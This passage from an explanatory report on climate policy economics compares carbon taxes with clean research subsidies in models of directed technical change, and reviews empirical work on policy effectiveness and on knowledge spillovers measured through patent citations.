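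This fits Fischer and Newell's finding that a carbon price is the strongest single policy, but it does not test their combination of policies. Stechemesser and colleagues compared taxes with standards, bans, labels and subsidies for adopting clean technology. They did not include research subsidies, and their method would probably miss the effects of those subsidies anyway, because it looks for sudden drops in emissions. They also did not estimate what the policies cost.

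The effects of combined policies are hard to separate, as in Britain. Emissions from its electricity sector dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power companies in 2013. Earlier studies attributed most of the drop to that price. But in the same period, Britain also tightened air pollution standards, announced an end to coal power, and supported renewables through quotas, guaranteed prices and auctions.

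Some matches are also likely to be coincidences. Spread evenly, 1,500 policies over 25 years come to about one every three years in each sector of each country, so many drops would have occurred close in time to a policy even if policies had no effect. Some of the more striking percentages also come from very few cases. Subsidies alone accounted for 67 percent of successes in the electricity sectors of developing countries, which appears to be two cases out of three.

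Other researchers thought the study missed too much. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called it the most sophisticated study so far but said it left out the combined effect of thousands of smaller measures. Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London pointed out that most climate policies work slowly, by changing what people build and buy. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics cited Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, which created its carbon budgets without causing a sudden drop in emissions.

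These objections undermine the most quotable version of the result, which a 2024 University of Oxford article used as its headline: *96% of climate policy since 1998 failed*. The article counted 1,437 failures, which is 1,500 minus 63. But the 63 are drops in emissions, and most of them coincided with several policies, so the subtraction does not give the number of failed policies. It would also count a policy that cut emissions gradually as a failure.

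Later work has made the evidence on carbon pricing look less certain. The OECD's *What works* (2025) noted that carbon pricing had not consistently reduced electricity emissions in developing countries, partly because prices were too low. *The power of carbon pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a review of carbon pricing studies that Stechemesser and colleagues had cited to support their British and Chinese examples. Using stricter criteria, it found evidence of effectiveness for only nine schemes, eight in China and one in a region of the United States.

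Stechemesser and colleagues did not conclude that the other schemes had no effect, because most carbon prices are so low that any effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in emissions. Fischer and Newell's $7 price cuts emissions by 4.8 percent, which would also be hard to detect, since the smallest drop that Stechemesser and colleagues could detect ranged from 4.5 to 13 percent.

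## How does the best mix change when policy can redirect research?

Coal and gas technology never improves in Fischer and Newell's model, so a research subsidy can only add to clean research. In reality, many engineers work on better drilling equipment, gas turbines and petrol engines, and a government can give them reasons to work on something else. Models of directed technical change include this possibility by assuming that researchers follow profit, so a policy that changes profits also changes what they invent.

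Inventors do seem to respond this way. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found in 1999 that manufacturers made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable, and more energy efficient after oil prices rose. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cited this result and introduced a model that much later work has built on.

### Scientists who follow profit

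The model economy produces everything from two inputs, a dirty one such as fossil energy and a clean one such as renewable energy. Workers produce each input with its own kind of machine, and a fixed number of scientists improve the machines. In each five-year period, every scientist chooses the clean or dirty sector and tries to improve one of its machines. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent that lasts for that period. Each improvement builds on the latest machine in the same sector, so progress on gas turbines does not help scientists improve solar panels.

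If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either sector, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is the product of three effects. Each ratio below is clean divided by dirty, and α is the capital share, the share of income that goes to machines.

relative profit = (price ratio)^(1/(1 − α)) × (worker ratio) × (productivity ratio)

The first term is the price effect. An improvement is worth more if it helps to produce something expensive, which favours the less advanced sector. The second is the market size effect. An improvement is worth more in a sector with more workers, because that sector buys more machines. The third is the productivity effect. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage, which is worth more on a better machine.

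Suppose the capital share is 1/3, the elasticity of substitution is 3, and clean machines are a quarter as productive as dirty ones. An elasticity of 3 means that a 1 percent rise in the price of clean energy relative to dirty energy reduces its relative use by about 3 percent. Clean energy then costs about 2.5 times as much as dirty energy, and the price effect multiplies the relative profit from clean research by 4. The productivity effect divides it by 4, so the two cancel, leaving only the market size effect. The clean sector employs about 16 percent as many workers as the dirty sector, so clean research earns about 16 percent as much as dirty research.

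In *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) point out that profits from research are proportional to each sector's revenue, so we can check this by comparing revenues. When clean energy costs 2.5 times as much as dirty energy, people use a sixteenth as much clean energy as dirty, so the clean sector's revenue is about 16 percent of the dirty sector's.

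To make clean research equally attractive, the government has to multiply the reward for that research by about 6.3. Doing so through a subsidy would require it to pay about 84 percent of clean firms' research costs, compared with 50 percent under Fischer and Newell's rule. These figures leave out a small term for progress within the current period.

Without a subsidy, all the scientists work on dirty machines. Dirty productivity then grows by 2 percent a year, the rate in the 2012 calibration, while clean productivity stays constant. The table continues the example from the same starting point.

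| Research since the start | Clean productivity relative to dirty | Clean research profit relative to dirty | Factor needed to make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% | 6.3 |
| 10 years, all dirty | 21% | 12% | 8.3 |
| 35 years, all clean | 50% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 70 years, all clean | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Dirty technology keeps its lead because each year of dirty research makes the next year of it more profitable. A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. As clean technology catches up, the government can reduce the subsidy, and after about 70 years scientists would choose clean research without one.

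The main drawback of the switch is slower growth. At the start, most output depends on dirty machines, so improving them raises total output by about 1.7 percent a year, compared with about 0.3 percent for improving clean machines. The economy would need roughly 24 years of clean research to match the growth from five years of dirty research. If the government waited ten years before switching, matching that growth would take about 29 years, because the gap between clean and dirty technology would have widened.

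### When a temporary policy is enough

An environmental disaster in the 2012 model is damage so severe that the environment can never recover. Without policy, dirty output grows without limit and always causes a disaster. The elasticity of substitution determines whether a temporary policy can prevent it.

A temporary research subsidy is enough if the environment starts in good enough condition and the elasticity is at least 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when the capital share α is 1/3. Once clean technology is ahead, production shifts toward it, as research already has. With an elasticity of 3, dirty output eventually falls by about 2 percent a year without any tax on it.

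If the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy is between 1 and 1.5, scientists keep doing clean research after the subsidy ends, but dirty output still grows. Clean progress makes machines cheaper, including the ones that produce dirty energy, and clean energy is not a close enough substitute to meet all the extra demand. With an elasticity of 1.2, dirty output would grow by about 0.4 percent a year. The government would need permanent regulation to prevent a disaster.

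If the elasticity is below 1, the economy cannot grow without using more of both inputs. Scientists then favour whichever technology is behind, so a temporary subsidy does not permanently change what they work on. Only an end to growth averts disaster. This might be the case if the only clean option were to use less energy, for example by travelling more slowly.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy that are all above 1.5. They are between 2 and 3 for energy in general and above 3 for electricity production. But a temporary policy can last a long time. Acemoglu and colleagues note that carbon leaves the atmosphere more slowly than in their equations, so a real carbon tax would have to last longer.

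The best mix also depends on the kind of invention. Some inventions, such as filters, reduce pollution from a dirty machine without replacing it. In a version of the model with such inventions, research subsidies have to be permanent, and they reduce long-run growth by drawing scientists away from raising productivity.

If dirty energy depends on a fuel that becomes more expensive as it runs out, clean research may eventually become more profitable without a subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues concentrated on the case in which the fuel is not scarce, partly because the world is unlikely to run short of coal for a long time.

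All of this depends on scientists being able to change sectors. If they were assigned at random to clean or dirty research, a temporary subsidy could not prevent a disaster, and the government would need a carbon tax that kept rising forever.

### Why a carbon tax is not enough

A carbon tax also encourages clean research, because it shrinks the market for dirty energy. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a model by Stephie Fried, calibrated to the oil shocks of the 1970s, in which a government wants to cut emissions by 30 percent in 20 years. The carbon tax it needs is 19.2 percent lower if research responds to the tax than if it does not.

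So a government could use the tax alone to redirect scientists. In the 2012 model, a tax at rate τ on dirty energy multiplies the relative profit of clean research by (1 + τ)^ε, where ε is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 3, a tax of about 85 percent raises the relative profit by the full factor of 6.3. If the damage from emissions justifies a tax of only 20 percent, that tax raises it by a factor of 1.7, and a subsidy can provide the remaining factor of 3.7. Raising the tax to 85 percent instead would push people into using clean energy while it is still expensive, the same kind of waste as in the earlier example of the coal plant facing an $83 tax.

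A tax equal to the damage does not by itself give scientists the right incentives, because inventors receive only the early part of an invention's value, and the value of clean inventions comes later. Suppose an improved gas turbine and an improved solar panel each bring society $17 million of benefits over fifteen years, net of climate damage. The turbine brings $10 million in the first five years, $5 million in the next five and $2 million in the last five, as its market shrinks. The solar panel brings the same amounts in reverse order, as its market grows. If patents last five years, the turbine's inventor can earn at most $10 million and the solar panel's inventor at most $2 million.

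Longer patents would narrow this gap without closing it. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous show that even if patents lasted forever, inventors would earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs. During a transition to clean energy, most later inventions will be clean, so the market would still undervalue clean research more than dirty research.

This answers one argument for subsidising all research equally once the carbon price is right. A general subsidy that doubled both rewards would give the two inventors $20 million and $4 million, and scientists would still prefer turbines. Because the number of scientists is fixed, the subsidy would raise their pay but not the total amount of research.

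The best policy in the 2012 model therefore combines a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean research, and a subsidy for buying machines of both kinds. The machine subsidy offsets the markup that patent holders charge over production cost. The policy has one instrument for each of the three market failures, in line with the Tinbergen rule.

### What it costs to leave out the subsidy or to wait

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated these costs in what they called a simple quantitative example. They set the initial productivity gap to match the world's use of fossil and non-fossil energy between 2002 and 2006, and defined a disaster as 6°C of warming. They tried two values for the elasticity of substitution, 3 and 10, rather than estimating it.

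They also tried two discount rates, which measure how much less people value later benefits. The 0.1 percent annual rate comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and the 1.5 percent rate comes from Nordhaus. Each loss in the table is relative to starting the best policy immediately and is equivalent to losing that percentage of consumption in every period.

| Policy | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
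|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, no research subsidy | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 3.15% |
| Best policy after a 10-year delay | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| Best policy after a 30-year delay | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

Leaving out the subsidy does less harm when the elasticity is high. If the world uses a sixteenth as much clean energy as dirty energy, an elasticity of 3 implies that clean machines are a quarter as productive as dirty ones, as in the example. With an elasticity of 10, they must be about two-thirds as productive, since even a small disadvantage would drive most buyers away. Clean research could then close the gap in about 21 years instead of 70, and a tax of about 28 percent, instead of 85 percent, would be enough to redirect scientists.

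In the paper's case with an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 1.5 percent, going without the subsidy leads to a loss of 1.66 percent of consumption. This loss is a better measure of what the subsidy is worth than the change in the initial carbon tax, which has to be 40 times as high without the subsidy. That ratio is large because the tax is very small with the subsidy, as clean energy takes over so quickly that it hardly needs a tax.

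The cost of delay varies much more, from 0.04 to 8.50 percent for a ten-year delay. It is highest when the elasticity is high and people care almost as much about the future as the present. If clean energy can fully replace dirty energy, improvements to dirty machines during the delay soon become useless. The cost is lowest in the one case where the best policy does not move scientists to clean research until about year 50, so waiting ten years changes little. That policy also lets temperatures rise for about 300 years, almost to the 6°C limit.

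Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that relying on the tax alone is typically less costly than delaying the best policy, but their results support this only at the lower discount rate. At the higher rate, 1.5 percent, leaving out the subsidy costs more than waiting 30 years to start the best policy.

### Estimates from American energy firms

*Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) develops a more detailed model and estimates much of it from data on 1,576 innovative American energy firms between 1975 and 2004. They accounted for about 70 percent of industrial patents in the US energy sector.

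The economy in this model makes many products, each with either clean or dirty technology, whichever is cheaper. A typical invention makes one technology about 6 percent more productive for one product. About 4 percent of inventions are breakthroughs, which overtake the leading technology even if it belongs to the other sector. Judging from the firms' patents, clean technology led for only about 9 percent of products. For 11 percent of products, dirty technology was at least 20 typical inventions ahead, which would make it more than three times as productive.

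With no policy, clean research soon falls to almost nothing and temperatures rise by another 11°C over 200 years. Under the best policy, the research subsidy is very high for the first few decades and then falls as clean research becomes profitable without it. The carbon tax starts very low, rises to almost 90 percent by year 130 and returns to zero by about year 180, when very little dirty production remains. The temperature increase stays below 2°C.

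According to a summary on the economics website VoxEU, the subsidy redirects the scientists, so the tax only has to deal with emissions. The tax can start low because replacing dirty energy is expensive while clean technology is far behind, and it rises as the replacement becomes cheaper. This schedule assumes that the government can commit to taxes more than a century ahead.

The researchers then compared other policies with the best one. They estimated that US policy already amounted to a 43 percent subsidy for clean research, because federal money paid for 49 percent of research spending at clean firms and 11 percent at dirty ones. The 23 percent carbon tax in the table corresponds to a US government forecast that a tonne of CO2 would cause $45 of damage in 2050.

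| Policy | Loss relative to the best policy |
|---|---|
| Constant 63% research subsidy and 13% carbon tax | 1.0% |
| 43% research subsidy and 23% carbon tax | 1.2% |
| Best policy after a 50-year delay | 1.7% |
| Best carbon tax, no research subsidy | 1.9% |
| 43% research subsidy, no carbon tax | Almost 100% |

In this model, having both a carbon tax and a research subsidy matters more than setting either one exactly right. Even when both are fixed at constant rates, they do better than a tax alone that the government can adjust over time. Without the subsidy, the carbon tax has to rise above 300 percent, because it must redirect research as well as reduce emissions. MIT News described the effect of relying on the tax alone as "a 1.9 percent annual drop in consumption".

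The 1.7 percent loss from waiting 50 years looks small next to the 2012 figures, partly because the 2016 model has no disaster threshold. Warming does steadily increasing damage but never causes a collapse. People also consume more during the delay. By the end of the delay, dirty technology is so far ahead that a quick switch is no longer worth the cost, and the best policy from then on is milder than if the government had started at once. The switch then takes about 300 years. If climate damage is five times as high as the researchers assumed, the best policy after the delay is stricter, and the loss rises to about 12.5 percent.

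High early research subsidies remain part of the best policy under most other assumptions. The researchers assumed that subsidies waste an amount equal to 10 percent of the money spent, citing the solar panel manufacturer Solyndra, which received about $500 million from the Department of Energy and went bankrupt. Doubling the waste barely changes the results. The best carbon tax is more sensitive to the assumptions. If new inventions depend more on firms' existing knowledge and less on how many scientists they hire, research is harder to redirect, and the peak tax rises from almost 90 percent to 530 percent.

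### Why research matters more here than in static models

These results don't contradict Fischer and Newell's ranking, in which a carbon price was the cheapest single policy and a research subsidy the most expensive, because they ranked each policy on its own. The losses of 1.02 to 3.15 percent in the 2012 model and 1.9 percent in the 2016 model come from using a carbon tax alone instead of a tax and a subsidy together.

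The last row of the 2016 table fits their ranking, since a research subsidy without a carbon tax does far worse than a tax without a subsidy. But the comparison is unfair to the subsidy, because 43 percent is too small to redirect research without a tax. Neither paper calculates the cost of using the best research subsidy alone. In the 2012 model, a large enough subsidy can prevent a disaster by itself when clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. However, it does little to reduce emissions until clean technology catches up, which takes decades in the example, while a tax reduces them immediately.

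Research still matters more in these models than in Fischer and Newell's, partly because the goal is different. Fischer and Newell asked how to cut emissions by 4.8 percent, and switching from coal to gas is a cheap way to achieve much of that. Acemoglu and colleagues asked how to replace fossil energy almost entirely over a century or more, and research that speeds up this transition saves money for much longer.

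The reason for the subsidy is also different. Fischer and Newell's research subsidy corrects for spillovers, so it would be worth paying even if CO2 were harmless. The subsidy in the 2016 model is meant to change what scientists work on. If CO2 were harmless, that model would have no research subsidy, because the supply of scientists is fixed and paying them more does not produce more research.

That also changes how to count the research a subsidy displaces. Popp treated it as a loss to other fields. In these models, the scientists would otherwise have improved fossil fuel technology. Moving them still reduces growth somewhat, but it also stops dirty energy from becoming cheaper, so clean technology needs to improve less to compete.

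## Does the case for research subsidies survive other assumptions?

The case for a large early research subsidy comes mainly from the 2012 model and its 2016 successor, in which researchers keep improving fossil fuel technology until a policy moves them to clean technology. Other economists who have since changed the 2012 model's assumptions generally still favor both a carbon tax and a research subsidy, but they disagree about how large each should be, how long it should last, and which one a government should choose if it can have only one.

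### How easily does clean energy replace dirty energy?

In *The environment and directed technical change: comment*, Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne (2011) reprogrammed the 2012 model and objected to both of its values for the elasticity of substitution, 3 and 10. With an elasticity of 10, the carbon tax starts at only $10 a tonne and then falls, but economic growth drops from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent in the first decade. With an elasticity of 3 and the lower discount rate, the tax starts at $45, keeps rising and lasts for more than 150 years.

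Hourcade and colleagues thought the true elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy was below 1. According to surveys of petrol demand, a 10 percent price rise reduces demand by 3 to 6 percent. In the 2012 model, the same rise in the price of dirty energy reduces demand for it by about 15 percent if the elasticity is 3, and by about 24 percent if it is 10. When Hourcade and colleagues used an elasticity of 0.5, the tax started at $350 a tonne and reached $1,000 within thirty years, and the economy had to stop growing to keep the climate under control.

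The petrol surveys are weak evidence for such a low value. They date from 1998 and 2004, when drivers could respond to a high price by driving less or buying a smaller car, but hardly anyone could buy a practical electric one. The surveys therefore measure how much people cut back on petrol rather than how readily they would switch to a clean alternative. Hourcade and colleagues noticed that an elasticity below 1 also conflicts with history. It would lead scientists in the model to choose clean research without a subsidy, but most real energy research has gone into fossil fuels.

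Direct estimates vary widely. Wiskich's thesis, *Essays on modelling the economics of energy and the climate*, cites studies from 2011 to 2020 with values of about 0.5 (Pelli), 1.6 (Lanzi and Sue Wing), 2 (Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte) and 10 (Stöckl and Zerrahn). The value of 2 depends on data from Luxembourg, which Papageorgiou and colleagues meant to leave out because it trades so much of its electricity. When Wiskich removed Luxembourg, the estimate went beyond perfect substitution, which makes no sense as a measurement.

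Wiskich made his own estimate of the elasticity for wind and solar power, using data from 34 mostly rich countries between 1995 and 2018. His two preferred calculations gave 5.7 and 20, and he concluded that the elasticity was at least 3.

Estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods. Some measure how the mix of energy changes after prices change, which probably gives estimates that are too low, because a coal plant can keep running for years after wind power becomes cheaper. Wiskich compared each country's electricity output with its wind and solar generation and its fossil fuel plants. He thought this method probably gave values that were too high. It is also unlikely to produce a value below 1, because many countries generated plenty of electricity with almost no wind or solar power. For electricity, the true value is therefore probably above 1.5, the point at which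 a temporary subsidy can be enough in the 2012 model. The evidence is too imprecise to choose between 3 and 10.

### What if substitution gets harder?

These estimates mostly describe countries with little wind and solar power. As wind and solar grow, more of their power arrives when demand is already met and goes to waste, while other plants still have to be ready for evenings without wind. In Wiskich's simple model of an electricity grid, the elasticity is above 4 until wind and solar supply about half of the electricity, and then falls to around 1. The model leaves out storage, which would delay the fall.

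In *Optimal climate policy with directed technical change, extensive margins and decreasing substitutability*, Wiskich (2019) added a milder version of this to the 2012 model. The elasticity is 4 until clean energy reaches half of the total, and 2 after that. The second half of dirty energy is harder to replace, so future pollution is higher. The best carbon tax therefore starts higher, and the subsidy can be smaller. The tax also keeps rising, whereas it eventually returns to zero if the elasticity stays at 4.

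### How long does the carbon tax have to last?

The 2012 model also removes carbon from the atmosphere too quickly. Hourcade and colleagues calculated that 1.5°C of warming would disappear within about eighty years in the model. When they instead assumed that a quarter of all emissions stay in the atmosphere forever, the carbon tax never returned to zero, even when clean and dirty energy were close substitutes.

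They also tried lowering the disaster threshold from 6°C to 4°C of warming, while keeping the original rule for removing carbon. With an elasticity of 10, the starting tax rose from $10 to about $40 a tonne. With an elasticity of 3, it started at around $200 and reached $600 after a century. The tax therefore needs to be higher and last longer under these assumptions, but there is still a reason for a subsidy, and Hourcade and colleagues agreed that combining the two is better than using a carbon price alone.

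Their objection to the fixed number of scientists is more relevant to the subsidy. Because that number is fixed, the 2012 model can show how to divide research between clean and dirty technology, but not how much research society should pay for. When they let people choose between research and other work, the best policy put 37 percent of the population into research in one version and 47 percent in another, where the economy grew by 8.2 percent a year. They took these absurd results as a sign of a structural problem. The model is therefore a poor guide to the size of a research budget.

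### How high must a tax be to redirect scientists?

If clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, research in a sector becomes more profitable as more scientists join it, because their inventions enlarge its market. So a scientist does best by working on dirty machines if all the others do, and the same holds for clean machines. Wiskich (2019) pointed out in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change* that both outcomes can be stable under the same policy.

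The tax needed to redirect research therefore depends on how scientists move. A high tax can persuade one scientist to switch while all the others stay. A lower tax is usually enough if they all switch together, and a still lower one can keep them in clean research once they are there. The table gives the loss under each rule from using a carbon tax without a research subsidy, relative to the best policy, using the revised figures from Wiskich's thesis.

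| The tax is high enough to | Elasticity 10, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, discount rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one scientist switch alone | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 1.48% |
| Make all scientists switch together | 0.54% | 0.91% | 1.84% | 1.48% |
| Keep scientists in clean research | 0.22% | 0.37% | 1.65% | 1.30% |
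| Make one switch alone, then keep them all there | 0.65% | 1.09% | 1.71% | 1.36% |

Acemoglu and colleagues used the first rule. Their published loss for the last column was 3.15 percent, which Wiskich attributes to an apparent programming error. The last rule seems the most realistic, because scientists start in dirty research and a government can lower the tax after they have left it. Under that rule, the subsidy is worth 0.65 to 1.71 percent, compared with 1.02 to 3.15 percent in the original paper.

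The correction makes the subsidy less valuable, but at the 1.5 percent discount rate, going without it still costs more than waiting 30 years to start the best policy. With an elasticity of 10, waiting costs more if the lowest tax is enough from the start.

### Longer patents and borrowed knowledge

Patents in the 2012 model last only five years, so longer patents should reduce the need for a research subsidy. Greaker and Heggedal (2012) reported that longer patents could remove that need altogether. But Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018) also allowed longer patents and still found that a research subsidy alone did better than a carbon tax alone.

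Wiskich tested 20-year patents in several versions of his 2019 model. The patents reduced the loss from relying on a tax alone by 3 to 28 percent, so most of the case for a subsidy remained.

The best subsidy in the 2018 model was extremely high and permanent. Wiskich traced this to the assumption that research in a sector becomes almost infinitely productive as the number of researchers there approaches zero. The last few scientists working on dirty technology would then earn so much that only an enormous subsidy could draw them away. The model also treats subsidies as free, so the government has no reason to limit them. The permanent subsidy is therefore probably a product of how the model calculates research productivity, and not a good reason to adopt one in practice.

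Rob Hart reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, finding that carbon taxes matter far more than research subsidies. In his model, researchers in one sector can use knowledge from others. He gives the example of windmills, which in 1900 had wooden frames and cloth sails. Someone returning to wind power in 2000 could use a century of progress in other industries. Clean technology can therefore catch up more easily and needs less help.

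Hart also assumed that adding researchers to a sector brings very little extra progress. In his model, doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 14 percent, compared with 62 percent in the 2018 model. Wiskich thought this assumption made rapid progress in clean energy unrealistically expensive. Renewable energy patents rose from about 36,000 a year in the early 2000s to more than 400,000 a year a decade later, while public research budgets in rich countries only roughly tripled. Patents are a rough measure of progress, but these figures suggest that Hart's model undervalues research subsidies.

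Spillovers between sectors also affect when each policy is useful. In a model from Wiskich's thesis, researchers gain less from these spillovers than Hart's model might suggest, because they capture only part of the benefit. The model's best policy starts with a carbon tax of $60 a tonne, which then grows roughly in line with income, and a clean research subsidy that lasts a few decades. After that, the tax and the spillovers attract more clean research than is worthwhile, so the best subsidy falls slightly below zero.

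### Could the transition happen without policy?

In the 2012 model, the technology that is ahead tends to stay ahead. Lemoine (2017), in *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply*, argued that this fits history poorly, because inventions such as the steam engine moved Britain from wood to coal without government subsidies for coal research. His model assumes a different relationship between machines and the resources they use, such as coal, gas or wind.

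A power plant needs both turbines and gas, and better turbines can only partly substitute for more gas. As turbines improve, the supply of gas increasingly limits how much electricity the plant can produce, so another improvement is worth less. Scientists eventually earn more by working on a less advanced technology. Lemoine showed that this can happen only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and resources is below 1. He used 0.4, whereas the 2012 model implies exactly 1. He set the elasticity between clean and dirty energy, a separate parameter, at 1.8.

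With no climate policy, his model economy moves from coal to gas and then to renewables. The move from gas to renewables takes about 100 years if research is very productive and more than 400 years if it is not. Either way, it comes too late to prevent temperatures from rising by another 3.3°C to 4.8°C between 2015 and 2095, and fossil fuel use continues even after renewables become the largest energy source.

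A research subsidy can start the transition immediately, and the government can phase it out over the following decades. A carbon tax is much worse at starting the transition, because only a very high tax moves many scientists to clean research in the near term. But the subsidy cannot eliminate the remaining fossil fuel use, so the best policy adds a carbon tax that starts low and rises.

Lemoine found that the best tax alone was worth 40 to 60 percent as much as the best subsidy alone, and that adding the tax to the subsidy increased the total value by 15 to 20 percent. The subsidy alone therefore provides about 85 percent of the full package's value, and the tax alone provides between a third and a half. But in Popp's model, the tax alone provided almost all of the gain.

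Lemoine's ranking depends on acting soon. If no policy can start for 50 years, the tax alone is worth up to 50 percent more than the subsidy alone. The tax also does at least as well if people care almost as much about the future as the present, and can do substantially better if warming causes more damage than he assumed.

The value of 0.4 is also uncertain. It is based on estimates of how easily labour and capital can replace energy, adapted to the energy supply sector, which differs slightly from how easily a better turbine can replace gas. Lemoine also found that his model could not match current energy markets with a value close to or above 1. This is some evidence for his assumption, but only within his model.

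### Why do the models rank the two policies differently?

Wiskich proposed an explanation that mainly concerns energy's share of the economy rather than research. The 2012 model, the 2018 model and Lemoine's all treat the economy as if it produced everything from energy. In these models, a tax that reduces energy production by 1 percent also reduces total output by about 1 percent. In reality, energy accounts for about 4 percent of output, so the loss is closer to 0.04 percent. The damage from warming is the same in either case.

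The main drawback of using a tax alone is that it has to be high enough to redirect research. In Wiskich's model, the starting tax is $60 a tonne with a subsidy and $143 without one. If that increase costs the economy only a twenty-fifth as much, the tax alone becomes a much better policy.

He tested this by running the model with and without the rest of the economy, treating subsidies as free in both versions. With the rest of the economy included, a subsidy alone caused 2.9 times as much loss as a tax alone. Without it, a subsidy alone caused 5 percent as much loss as a tax alone.

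Lemoine's results for renewable energy quotas also suggest that his model exaggerates costs. He describes quotas that appear to cost 20 percent of consumption if the calculation ignores their effect on research, but produce a 7 percent gain if it includes that effect. A 20 percent loss is implausibly large for a rule about a sector that accounts for a few percent of output. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because a large enough quota can create a market for clean inventions and so redirect research without a subsidy.

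The ranking depends not only on the size of the energy sector but also on whether researchers can move into it from other fields. Wiskich's 2019 model already included the rest of the economy. With an elasticity of 4 and a fixed number of energy researchers, a tax alone lost 0.04 percent relative to the best policy and a subsidy alone lost 0.18 percent. When researchers could also move into energy from other fields, the tax lost 0.18 percent and the subsidy 0.15 percent. The best policy then brings in many extra clean researchers for a while, and a tax is an inefficient way to attract them.

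In the main version of his later model, which counts some waste from subsidies, using only a subsidy costs 3.3 times as much as using only a tax. The ratio falls to 1.9 either if energy is 5 percent of the economy instead of 4 percent, or if the government can use both policies from 2050 onwards. If people give future benefits less weight, the two policies do about equally well.

Wiskich and Lemoine therefore rank the two policies differently, but both find that a subsidy does relatively better when people discount the future more heavily, and that a tax does relatively better when warming does more damage. A subsidy is also most useful as an early, temporary policy, while a tax is better at dealing with the emissions that remain.

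The table compares the main conclusions across these models.

| Conclusion | Does it hold? | How the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy uses both a carbon tax and a research subsidy | Yes | The subsidy has a small role in Hart's model and a large one in Lemoine's |
| Delay is costly | Yes, but the cost varies | Waiting ten years costs 0.04% to 8.50% in the 2012 model and 0.20% to 0.30% in Wiskich's 2019 model |
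| The research subsidy matters more than the tax | No | It does in Lemoine's model and the 2018 model, but not in Hart's or the main version in Wiskich's thesis |
| The research subsidy is temporary | Usually | It lasts a few decades in Lemoine's model and Wiskich's thesis, but is permanent in the 2018 model |
| The carbon tax is temporary | No | It can return to zero in the 2012 model, but not if some carbon stays in the atmosphere forever |

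## Does clean research benefit others more than dirty research does?

Spillovers common to all research justify only a general subsidy. The models of directed technical change favour a special subsidy for clean research because it moves scientists out of dirty research. If clean research had larger spillovers than dirty research, that would be another reason for the special subsidy.

Even a big difference in spillovers would justify only a moderately higher subsidy. Suppose dirty research brings others $1 for every $1 the inventor earns. Inventors then capture half the value, and under Fischer and Newell's rule the government should pay half the cost. If the figure for clean research is $1.50, inventors capture 40 percent and the government should pay 60 percent. But in the earlier example, clean research needed a subsidy of about 84 percent to be as profitable as dirty research.

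### Tracing knowledge through patents

Patent applicants have to list the earlier patents their invention builds on, so economists use these citations to trace how knowledge spreads. For example, a 2011 patent for an X-ray machine cites a 2004 patent for a device that limits the current from a hybrid car's battery, which in turn cites a 2000 patent for a hybrid car. Citations to an inventor's own earlier patents do not count as spillovers, because the inventor already benefits from them.

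Citations miss much of the knowledge that spreads, because many inventors never patent their work and engineers also share knowledge when they change jobs, talk to suppliers or attend conferences. Some citations also reflect no learning. An unfinished 2017 draft by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cites a finding that patent examiners, rather than inventors, add 63 percent of the citations on the average patent. It also cites a survey in which inventors were fully aware of less than a third of the patents that their own patents cited.

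### The citation premium

Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, analysed about 3 million citations to 1.26 million inventions from 1950 to 2005. They compared clean and dirty patents from the same sector, patent office and year, because offices differ in how many citations they require and older patents have had more time to be cited. They also adjusted for signs of a patent's quality, such as the number of countries where the inventor applied for protection.

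| Sector | Clean technology | Dirty technology | Coefficient | Extra citations to clean patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Biofuel | Petrol | 0.229 | 26% |
| Cars | Electric cars | Combustion engines | 0.350 | 42% |
| Energy | Renewables | Fossil fuel generation | 0.485 | 62% |
| Lighting | LEDs | Incandescent bulbs | 1.596 | 393% |
| All four | | | 0.426 | 53% |

The paper reports an overall premium of 43 percent, which is the coefficient of 0.426 read directly as a percentage. But the statistical model is exponential, so the coefficient means that clean patents receive *e*^0.426, or about 1.53, times as many citations. The last column of the table and the other premiums below use this conversion.

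The premium remained in most of the checks that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tried, including when they dropped citations added by examiners. In the 2017 draft, which covers only cars and electricity, it was still about 40 percent when they compared clean and dirty patents by the same inventor. It fell to 28 percent when they counted only citations from other technological fields. That may be the better estimate of spillovers, since a citation within a field sometimes shows only that two inventions are similar.

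They also used a version of the method that Google developed to rank web pages, which gives more weight to citations from influential patents. The rank of patent *i* is

*r*(*i*) = *a*/*N* + (1 − *a*) × the sum of *r*(*j*)/*B*(*j*) over every patent *j* that cites *i*

where *N* is the number of patents, *B*(*j*) is the number of citations that patent *j* makes, and *a* is a constant that gives even uncited patents some rank. A patent that cites two others passes half of its influence to each, while one that cites twenty passes on a twentieth. Clean patents also ranked higher on this measure.

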